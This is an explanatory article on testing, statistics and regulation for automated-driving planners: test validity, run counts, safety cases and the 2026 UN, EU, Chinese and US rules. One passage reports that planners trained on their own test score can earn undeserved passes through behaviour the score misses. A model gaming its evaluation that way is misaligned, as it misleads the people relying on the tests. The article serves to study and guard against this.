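The critical-configuration method of Sifakis and colleagues uses only test cases that have a safe response, and focuses on the moment when a driver must choose between waiting and going. Let *T* be the time the car needs to cross and leave the conflict zone, and *v* the speed limit on the other road. Going first is safe only if the arriving vehicle is at least *vT* away. At 14 m/s with 4 seconds to cross, that is 56 m. For a merge, the tester adds the distance the arriving vehicle needs to brake.

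The tester then varies how far away the arriving vehicle and a stationary vehicle beyond the junction start, staying close to the smallest distances at which the vehicle under test can safely go first. The possible verdicts are safe waiting, safe progress, rule violation, blockage and collision.

Li and colleagues applied the method to eight autopilots in simulation. For the four end-to-end systems, the percentages below are the share of test cases with a safety failure:

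| | InterFuser | MILE | TransFuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Changing lane | 16.3% | Never proceeded | Never proceeded | Never proceeded |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 65.5% | 60.3% | 71.5% | Failed from every starting state |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 6.7% | 23.3% | Never proceeded | Failed from every starting state |

The four modular autopilots did little better at yield-sign crossings, failing in 47.5% to 61.2% of cases. These figures don't predict failure rates on real roads, because the tests cluster around the hardest decisions. The end-to-end systems are also research models with top speeds between 4 and 6.5 m/s, so the tests may miss faults that appear only at higher speeds.

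CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so Li and colleagues ran each case five times in their study of end-to-end autopilots. In one case, InterFuser had to merge from a standstill with the arriving car 11.3 m away. It merged safely in two runs, waited safely in one, hit the arriving car in another, and was hit by it in the last.

The researchers call an autopilot irrational if it passes a hard case and then fails an easier one. All four end-to-end systems did this in at least one type of scenario, but only one of the modular ones did. Chance may explain some of these failures. In four easier merging cases, InterFuser had an accident in one run out of five. A planner with a 5% chance of failure in every case would complete five runs without an accident 77% of the time, so its failures would be scattered over easy and hard cases.

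### Are the tests themselves valid?

Li and colleagues argue that many test methods lack validity because they fail autopilots for crashes that no driver could have avoided, or pass autopilots that have shown no skill. Their evidence on unfair failures is strong. Reviewers blamed other simulated vehicles for 151 of the 192 accidents produced by a test generator called AV-Fuzzer. Another generator produced 52 accidents, but 48 of them repeated the other four with changes that should not have mattered to the car.

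These figures are a good reason to check what caused a simulated crash before counting it as a failure, but a weaker reason to exclude crashes caused by other drivers breaking the rules. Li and colleagues would not count a crash as a failure if another vehicle caused it by running a stop sign. But real drivers run stop signs, and a careful driver avoids some of the crashes that would otherwise follow. A driver model could help the tester decide which of these crashes to count.

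A planner can pass a test by luck. In one example, two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 m of the merge point at once. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 m, they cannot collide, even if the automated car ignores the other one completely. To find such cases, the tester can replace the planner with a dummy that does not react. If the dummy passes, a pass by the planner is no evidence that it noticed the hazard.

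Li and colleagues want every test to force the car to change its speed. Some easy cases are still worth keeping, because they can reveal a car that stops for no reason.

A planner may also do the right thing for the wrong reason. It might wait behind the van because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The tester can remove the oncoming car and rerun the scene. If the planner still waits, the car was not the reason. The planner's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Seo and Joa cite work in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene.

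Training a planner on the score used to test it can also produce undeserved passes. Poutine's developers used the rater feedback score as a reward in training, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of its gain to this. Sun and colleagues used the same score to train the part of their planner that ranks trajectories. Waymo hides the test ratings, so neither model could memorise them, but a model can still learn behaviour that the score doesn't penalise, such as passing too close to a van.

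Checking for this requires a measure that the developers did not train on, as Dussa-Zieger and colleagues recommended in 2021 for systems that exploit their reward. Guan and colleagues similarly want claims about a planner to be based on both recorded drives and closed-loop tests. Seo and Joa ran a closed-loop test in which their method passed 262 of 300 scenes and the original model passed 252. But they had trained the version they tested in the same simulator rather than on Waymo's ratings, so the result does not validate the version that scored 8.135.

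### A specification for the van test

The test below uses rules as its main oracle. Its values are examples that a real developer would have to justify.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Setting | Closed-loop simulation of a straight road with one lane each way and a limit of 50 km/h. A stationary van, 5 m long and 2 m wide, blocks the lane. The automated car starts 20 m behind it at 5 m/s. One oncoming car holds its speed and lane. |
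| Varied parameters | Oncoming car's speed, 8 to 14 m/s. Distance between the two cars at the point of pulling out, 60 to 200 m, plus some runs with no oncoming car. Van's sideways position, within 0.3 m. Van's colour, daylight and compass direction of the road. Random seeds for the sensor noise and the planner. |
| Hard limits | At least 0.8 m of clearance from every vehicle. While the car is in the oncoming lane, at least the RSS minimum distance from an approaching car. No braking above 3 m/s². |
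| Progress | If the road stays clear for 8 seconds in a row, the car has started to pull out by the end of them. It is back in its lane beyond the van within 60 seconds of the start. The preference cost stays below 15 points, plus 1 point for each second in which the road is not clear. |
| Verdict for one run | Pass if the run meets every hard limit and progress requirement. Otherwise fail, with the broken rule and the margin. Invalid if the simulator departed from the script before any contact. |

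The pull-out point is 10 m behind the van, and the tester calculates how far away the oncoming car would be if the car had reached that point at a steady 5 m/s. From there, the car needs the oncoming lane for about 4 seconds. In that time it travels 20 m, and an oncoming car at 14 m/s travels 56 m. With the same braking values as before, RSS requires 52 m between them at the end of the 4 seconds. Going first is therefore safe when the oncoming car is at least 128 m away, and the tester should place extra cases on either side of that distance. For the progress rule, the road counts as clear when no oncoming car is within 130 m ahead.

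The braking limit is strict because the oncoming driver does nothing that calls for an emergency stop. The tester must decide before testing what makes a run invalid and log every invalid run. Otherwise, the tester could too easily discard inconvenient failures as simulator faults.

Before testing the planner, the tester runs three dummy planners. The first stays behind the van and must fail for lack of progress. The second drives straight on and must hit the van. The third steers around the van at 5 m/s with 1.2 m of clearance and ignores traffic. It must fail when a car approaching at 14 m/s is less than 128 m away as the dummy pulls out. In cases where this dummy passes, a pass by the planner being tested does not show that the planner detected the oncoming car. A simple scripted driver that waits for the road to clear must pass every case, which confirms that the test is fair.

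The tester draws the exact parameter values only after the developers have frozen the software, so the developers cannot tune the planner to those values. Plans A and B both pass a typical run, so the tester cannot tell from a single verdict that Plan B has a higher chance of an emergency stop (3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000).

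## How many repeats and miles the evidence needs

A single pass shows that the planner can handle the van, but not how often it fails. To estimate the probability of failure, a tester repeats the test many times with new seeds and parameter values. A limited number of runs can make the planner look better than it is, so the tester also needs a confidence bound that the true failure probability is unlikely to exceed.

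### Runs without a failure

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, then *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A planner that fails one run in ten therefore passes ten runs in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of their scenarios ten times, which was enough to show that flaky results are common but would often miss a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

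To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the tester needs enough runs that a planner with failure probability *p* would pass all of them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs without a failure. For *p* = 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*. If the planner produces Plan C for 5 seeds in every 100, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

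The 95% describes the test procedure. A planner that fails at least 1% of the time would complete 299 runs without failing no more than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this planner's failure probability is below 1%, because that chance would also depend on what the tester believed before the test.

The tester can allow for some failures by planning more runs. At most one failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, supports the same 1% bound. Before starting, the tester has to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose developers instead change something after every failed attempt and begin again, with 299 runs per attempt. If the planner still fails 1% of the time, it has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least one attempt in ten.

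A planner with a 1% failure probability may fail one run in 100 wherever the oncoming car starts, or it may fail every time in 1% of the starting positions. The second fault is much easier to reproduce and fix. Repeating each failed case with new seeds shows which fault the planner has.

### Is the new version better?

Suppose the old planner fails the van test in 2% of runs and a retrained one in 1%. The number of runs of each version needed to detect the difference is approximately

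*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the tester would report a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. With 300 runs of each, the tester would expect six failures from one version and three from the other, and would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time.

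Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. Only cases that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. In the best case, where the new version fails only on cases that the old one also fails, about 800 pairs give 80% power. The reduction is smaller if the planner's own randomness decides many of the results, because the same version can then pass a case in one run and fail it in the next.

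Checking results along the way and stopping as soon as they look convincing raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary 5% test checked at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of a false alarm at one or more of them. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding runs to an inconclusive test causes the same problem. Their sequential test, STEP, lets a tester check the results after every pair of runs. The tester first sets the false-alarm limit and the maximum number of runs. After each pair, the number of successes so far for each version determines whether to continue, declare one version better or, at the maximum, give no verdict. STEP spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm over all these decisions. It needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

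A later method, N-SCORE, works like a bet. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each pair of runs by

1 + *ξ* × (new score − old score)

where the scores lie between 0 and 1 and *ξ*, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new version better as soon as it does. With *ξ* fixed at 0.5 and pass/fail scores, the stake grows by half each time only the new version passes and halves each time only the old one does. Eight wins without a loss take it to 25.6.

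N-SCORE also accepts graded scores, such as how much of a task the robot completed. On robot manipulation data, it needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs. A driving tester could similarly score clearance instead of pass or fail, but would then be comparing average clearance rather than failure rates. A planner that usually leaves 2 m and occasionally scrapes the van has a better average clearance than one that always leaves 1 m.

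### One rare scenario can dominate

The van is only one of many scenarios in the operational design domain (ODD). To get an overall failure rate, the tester weights each scenario by how often the car meets it:

overall failure rate = sum of (scenario frequency × failure probability)

Here is an invented example for a million encounters with other road users:

| Scenario | Encounters | Failure probability | Expected failures |
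|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 899,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |
| Passing a stopped van | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| Passing a van as a cyclist comes out from behind it | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |

The cyclist scenario accounts for 0.1% of the encounters and 87% of the failures. A tester who drew 299 encounters at random from ordinary traffic would have a 74% chance of missing it. If the fleet moved to a city where cyclists came out from behind vans ten times as often, this scenario alone would cause about 200 failures. The tester could calculate that from the new frequency without more tests, provided the cyclists behaved the same way.

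Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, apply this kind of weighting to image recognition. They divide the ODD into groups of situations and estimate how often each group occurs, taking into account that some features depend on others, as height does on age. Each group should be narrow enough that every test in it has the same probability of failure. If failures cluster in one part of a group, the tester has to split the group.

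In one experiment on pictures of pedestrians, the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Test sets that covered all combinations of features evenly gave a clearly different figure. Test sets that matched the real frequencies of the features came closer to the developer's figure, and those that also matched the dependencies between features came closer still. Covering every combination helps find faults, but the pass rate on those tests is not an estimate of performance in service.

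They also suggest Neyman allocation, a standard way to divide a fixed number of tests among groups. Each group gets tests in proportion to its frequency times the standard deviation of its results, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure probability. In the example above, the cyclist scenario would get about 9% of the tests, over 90 times its share of encounters. The calculation requires the failure probabilities that the tests are supposed to measure, so the tester has to estimate them first with a small trial.

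Common scenarios still need the most test runs. Showing that the cyclist scenario adds at most one failure per million encounters takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Showing the same for following another vehicle takes about 2.7 million, because even a tiny failure probability adds up over 899,000 encounters.

### 275 million miles

The zero-failure formula also works for miles. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), put this rate into the formula:

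*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Even then, the result would show only that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers. Showing that they are safer takes far longer, as Kalra and Paddock's figures make clear:

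| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025 were therefore too few to meet even the first requirement for deaths, but far more than enough for injuries.

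*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 11 billion, because Kalra and Paddock's improved fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. It does matter for very safe cars. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula behind the 11 billion gives about 70 million miles, which is too few to show that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, even if no deaths occur.

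The comparison with human drivers is also less certain than it appears from these figures. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They also cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. If every ADS crash is reported, however minor, a comparison with reported human rates would make the ADS look worse than it is.

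### Getting by with fewer miles

Counting less severe events reduces the number of miles needed. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance needed falls by the same factor. But using injuries to estimate the risk of death assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for an ADS as for human drivers. If an ADS halved the number of injuries by avoiding low-speed collisions, but each remaining injury was three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50%.

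In simulation, a tester can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous conditions more common than they are on the road and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose an oncoming driver speeds up during one pass in 10,000, and the tester includes this in 5,000 of 10,000 simulated runs. If 10 of those 5,000 runs fail, the estimated failure probability when the driver speeds up is 0.2%. Multiplied by 1 in 10,000, that gives one failure in 5 million passes from this cause. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to see one such failure. The method depends on knowing how often drivers speed up, and if the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. It also works badly if the planner is weakest in conditions that the tester has made rarer.

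Search methods use each result to choose the next test. If one run leaves 1.2 m beside the van and another leaves 0.9 m, the software tries more cases like the second. It can find failures quickly if small changes in the case produce small changes in clearance. But 50 failures in 1,000 searched runs do not mean a failure rate of 5%, because the search favors cases close to failure. A search that finds no failures does not give a confidence bound on the failure rate either.

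A Bayesian analysis combines new runs with earlier evidence. Suppose results from the previous version count as much as 200 clean runs, which makes the tester 87% sure that the failure probability is below 1%. After 99 more clean runs, the tester is 95% sure. Here the 95% is a degree of belief about the planner, but it depends on the assumption that the old results apply to the new version. If retraining has made them irrelevant, the 99 new runs alone support only a bound of about 3% at the same 95% level.

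### Guarantees for part of a scenario

QuantiVA combines search with a statistical guarantee for a scenario or a part of it. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QUANTIVA*, describe each scenario by parameters such as the other vehicle's speed, its distance and the weather. A run is safe if the car always stays at least 0.2 m from other road users. The method then works as follows:

1. It runs at least 1,000 simulations and trains a small neural network to predict the smallest distance in a run from the parameters.
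2. It runs a fresh random sample and records the largest prediction error, *λ*. With about 1,600 runs, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the error exceeds *λ* in at most 1% of cases.
3. Verification software tries to prove that the predicted distance minus *λ* is at least 0.2 m for every combination of parameters.
4. If the proof fails, the method collects more runs where the predictions are poor. If that does not help, it splits the scenario in two at the most influential parameter and starts again on each part.

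A part that passes step 3 gets the stronger of two safety labels. If the proof fails but no simulated run was unsafe, the part gets the weaker label, which is based only on those runs. By the zero-failure formula, 688 safe runs with no failures would support the same claim, that at most 1% of cases are unsafe, with 99.9% confidence.

Li, Qin and colleagues tested InterFuser in nine CARLA scenarios. Five earned one of the labels, and the other four contained unsafe runs. They then checked four of the safe scenarios by searching for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous cases found. The search found six failures among 3,150 runs in one scenario and none in the others. That scenario had the weaker label overall, and all six failures were outside the part that had earned the stronger label.

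Large prediction errors also helped the researchers find faults that a collision count would miss. InterFuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a red light that was far away or did not exist. The small network predicted this behaviour poorly, so *λ* was unusually large.

The guarantees cover 99% of the tested parameter combinations, not 99% of what a car meets on the road. In the braking scenario, for example, the vehicle ahead moved at only 2 to 2.5 m/s. The method also assumes that the simulator is deterministic. If CARLA gives different results for the same parameters, the remaining 1% includes unlucky runs as well as unsafe combinations, so the tester cannot conclude that 99% of combinations are safe every time. The simulations took about 390 hours per scenario on average, or 99.98% of the total time.

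### Finding the cause when a failure comes and goes

Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by shortening the test that produced it, a method called delta debugging. But if the failure occurs in only 30% of runs, a shortened test will pass its first run 70% of the time even if nothing that contributes to the failure was removed.

Valle and colleagues therefore normally run each candidate shortened test 30 times. They keep it if the failure occurs nearly as often as in the original test and measurements of the failure, such as its location, do not differ detectably. For example, a failure that occurred in 15 of 30 runs of the original test must occur in at least 12 of 30 runs of the shortened one. With so few runs, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that the two failures have the same cause.

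Running each candidate 30 times takes a long time, and with 50 runs each, some searches lasted more than a day. A faster method runs each candidate once and keeps shortening the test as long as a similar failure appears. It repeats the runs only when the failure disappears or the search ends, and returns to an earlier version of the test if it has removed too much. This saved a statistically significant amount of time in 6 of 14 scenarios involving lifts, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The study did not include cars, where an engineer might remove the oncoming vehicle, the sensor noise or the first half of the route from the test.

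### When simulators disagree

A failure may also come from the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same 70 m of road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two.

MultiSim runs every test in two simulators and searches for roads on which the system fails in both. The researchers then ran the failing tests five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator. Part of this gain comes from the method's design, because a MultiSim failure has already occurred in two of the three simulators.

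The choice of simulators mattered a lot. With one pair, 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping system but only 25% for another. The tests also used empty roads, so they provide little evidence about planners that must handle traffic.

Agreement between simulators does not prove that a failure would happen on a real road. Two of the three simulators use the same game engine, Unity, and could share its errors. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if that simulator models the tyres or the camera better than the others, so a tester who discards it without checking it on a test track could miss a fault.

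### What more runs cannot fix

These calculations assume independent runs. Suppose a tester creates 30 versions of the van scene and runs each with 10 seeds. If the scene decides the result and the seed hardly matters, the tester has 30 independent results, not 300. Thirty results without a failure support a failure probability below 9.5%, while 300 would support one below 1%. Road miles have the same problem if the cars repeat the same few streets. Testing new scenes or streets adds more evidence than repeating old ones.

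The exposure formula also leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. Recorded driving can put an upper bound on the failures this misses. If a million randomly chosen encounters all fit the list, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million of all encounters fall outside it. Even if the planner failed in all of those, they would add at most about 3 failures per million encounters. But somebody has to check that each recorded encounter really fits the list. A cyclist carrying a ladder, for example, may not belong in the ordinary cyclist scenario.

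Errors in the simulator do not average out either. If its tyres grip better than real ones, a car that would hit the van on a wet road may stop in time in all 2,995 runs. The confidence bound then holds only in the simulator. Testers can look for such errors by repeating a sample of runs, including some that passed, on a test track.

Finally, the evidence applies directly only to the software version that produced it. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph covers about 1.8 million miles a month. A developer that released a new planner every month and counted only the current version's miles would need about 15,000 such cars to reach 275 million miles before the next release. In practice, developers carry some evidence over from one version to the next. Running both versions on the same cases can show how much has changed, but two planners that differ in only one case in 100,000 will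 usually look identical over a few thousand runs.

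## Approval before release and monitoring on the road

After 2,995 clean runs of the van test, somebody has to decide whether to release the car. Developers set out the grounds for that decision in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is safe enough for a stated use. In some countries an authority reviews the safety case before the car goes on sale, while in others a regulator intervenes only after something has gone wrong.

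### A safety case for the van

The main claim might be that the ADS passes stopped vehicles without unreasonable risk on two-lane city roads with a limit of 50 km/h. Four smaller claims support it (the evidence is invented):

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives only trajectories that keep the hard limits. | A checker rejects all others, and the car always has a verified fallback. | A proof of the checker's formulas. Test drives with a deliberately bad planner. | Planner and checker may both misjudge the van's width. Wet brakes may be weaker than assumed. |
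| The car breaks a hard limit at fewer than 1 in 1,000 vans. | The test scenes match the mix of vans, traffic and weather in the ODD. | 2,995 simulated runs without a breach. Engineers repeated 100 of them on a test track. | The simulator may be wrong about the tyres. Nobody has listed every kind of scene. |
| The car does not wait behind the van without a reason. | The progress rule covers the whole encounter. | All 2,995 runs also met the progress rule. | Real queues of oncoming traffic may last longer than simulated ones. |
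| The company will notice if any of these claims is false. | The cars report clearances, rejected plans and long waits. | A trial in which engineers planted faults and then found them in the reports. | Some faults may not affect anything that the cars report. |

The case holds whether the planner returns Plan A or Plan B, because none of the claims refers to either plan. The developer therefore has to justify the planner's variation only where it could break a limit or cause a needless wait.

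Even with a breach rate below 1 in 1,000, a fleet that meets a million stopped vans a year could break a limit almost 1,000 times. If one breach in 200 ended in contact, that would mean about five collisions a year. A company that accepts at most one collision a year has to show a breach rate below 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 runs without a breach. It also needs evidence for the figure of one in 200, and data on human drivers may not provide it.

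A reviewer should start with the column of doubts. To test the doubt about the van's width, for example, the reviewer could ask for runs in which the planner's input understates that width by 40 cm, to see whether the checker still rejects the tight pass.

If a doubt remains, the company can release the car for a smaller ODD. To deal with the doubt about wet brakes, for example, it can exclude rain until the track tests on wet roads are done. This works only if the car reliably recognises a wet road and stops driving on it.

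### Four industry standards

Several standards describe what such a case should contain. None of them sets a failure rate for passing a van.

- ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera that misses a van in low sun. Developers have to set acceptance criteria for the residual risk and derive test targets from them. An annex gives guidance on machine learning.
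- UL 4600 asks for a safety case for the whole product but leaves the pass mark to the developer. For learned components, the developer has to address questions such as whether the training data cover the ODD.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the trained model and its data, and then argue that the model's remaining errors are tolerable.
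- ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of a whole ADS. The acceptance criteria apply to the risk of the complete system, of which a learned planner is one part.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for two texts that share most of their technical content, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal effect. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so tells the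 forum why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. After the vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the regulation a draft and gives countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, and it takes effect on the day of adoption, which would be the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country can also agree to the regulation but delay applying it.

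*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, describes the draft technical regulation. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, the people and procedures it uses to find and control risks, from development through to service on the road. Internal and external auditors check this system regularly. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, show that its simulators are credible, and submit a safety case. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

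The draft describes good driving in words. For instance, it requires the ADS to try to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision but does not say by how much. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

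This approach suits a planner that may return Plan A or Plan B, because the manufacturer can argue that both are acceptable. It also does not rely on the authority's own tests to establish a low failure rate, since the authority cannot run enough of them. But an audit of procedures is only indirect evidence about the car. A company with excellent procedures could still release a planner that squeezes past vans, and an auditor who read only the documents might not discover this.

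Much therefore depends on how strictly each authority assesses a safety case. Under Regulation 185, an approval from one country counts in others, so a manufacturer could be tempted to apply where the review is least strict. The UN has set up workshops, due to run until November 2028, to encourage countries to apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement.

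### Europe, China and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, combines a safety argument with fixed numbers. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than a manually driven vehicle's in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set the acceptance criteria, and a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 on US roads in 2013.

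To show such a rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Driving day and night, 1,500 cars would need about 2.3 years to reach that total. A manufacturer applying for approval therefore has to rely on simulation, track tests and less serious events.

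The 2022 regulation gives exact values for some manoeuvres. When another vehicle cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, *b* is the car's deceleration when braking (6 m/s² for most cars), *r* is the 0.1 seconds it may take to start braking and *s* is the 0.3 seconds it may take to reach full braking. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 0.83 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 m. The invented model driver with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds needed 18.7 m. That driver could not have avoided a crash after a cut-in at 15 m, but the same crash would break the EU rule if the other vehicle had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

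A fixed numerical requirement can also favour the more harmful of two outcomes. If a pedestrian steps out from a hidden position, the ADS must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Under a literal reading, a car that approaches a stopped bus at 40 km/h and hits a child at 20 km/h complies, while a car that approaches at 15 km/h and hits the child at 5 km/h does not, although it does far less harm. The regulation separately requires the ADS to drive in anticipation of hidden pedestrians, which should rule out the faster approach, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

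Manufacturers may depart from the listed values if they document their reasons and support them with data from service. The approval authority assesses the safety argument through spot checks and tests. Once the authority has approved the type, the regulation treats the residual risk as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

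The Commission will lift the limit of 1,500 first for automated valet parking, in which cars drive themselves within a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. The 2026 amendment lists test scenes for these cars, such as an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the authority sets the pass/fail criteria. Fixed tests are easier to write for such a narrow ODD than for city traffic.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 4 car that can't continue must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. This is more specific than "reach a safe state", and it matters in the van scene, where a car that stops beside the van blocks the oncoming lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)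 reports that China's representative said the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

The United States has no approval step of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. Sidley therefore thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It plans to accept comments until July 2027.

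| | Who judges the ADS before release | Numbers for driving behaviour | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Mostly described in words | Objection period still running |
| EU 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Yes, for cut-ins, crossings and pedestrians | In force |
| China GB 44721:2026 | National authorities | More detailed than the UN draft | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |
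| United States | Manufacturer | No federal rule for ADS driving | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

The US system lets companies release and correct software quickly, but a fault may first appear on a public road. An approval authority can find a weak argument or a missing test before release, but not a fault that occurs once in ten million miles, so both systems depend on monitoring after release.

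### Do end-to-end systems need their own rules?

Japan raised this question in a paper for the UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan accepts that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that people can see little of how the systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the group identify the problems, discuss whether they need special requirements, and only then amend the rules.

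Reproducibility is the easiest of the three concerns to address. Engineers can replay a planner's decision from a complete log, but the EU's 2022 regulation does not require one. It requires cars to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with the position, the software version and the time to within a second. A planner that runs ten times a second makes about 20 plans within that margin of error, and the required data do not include random seeds or rejected plans.

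If the planner squeezes past the van in every exact replay, investigators know that it will do so from those inputs, but not why. Rerunning the scene with small changes may show what triggered the manoeuvre, but this is slower and less certain than reading a written rule. Learned planners in modular systems have the same problem, so a regulation that covers only end-to-end systems would miss them.

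The Netherlands proposed a different approach later in October. Under its plan, manufacturers would add an AI management system to those they already run for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The new system would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid special test procedures for AI products and having to approve every model update again.

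There is a practical case for the Dutch plan. If a developer retrained its planner every month and each approval took three months, the cars would always run old software, with faults the developer had already fixed. But retraining to fix one fault can create another. A planner that has learned to wait longer behind school buses might also start waiting too long behind vans, and good records of the retraining would not reveal this unless somebody reran the van test.

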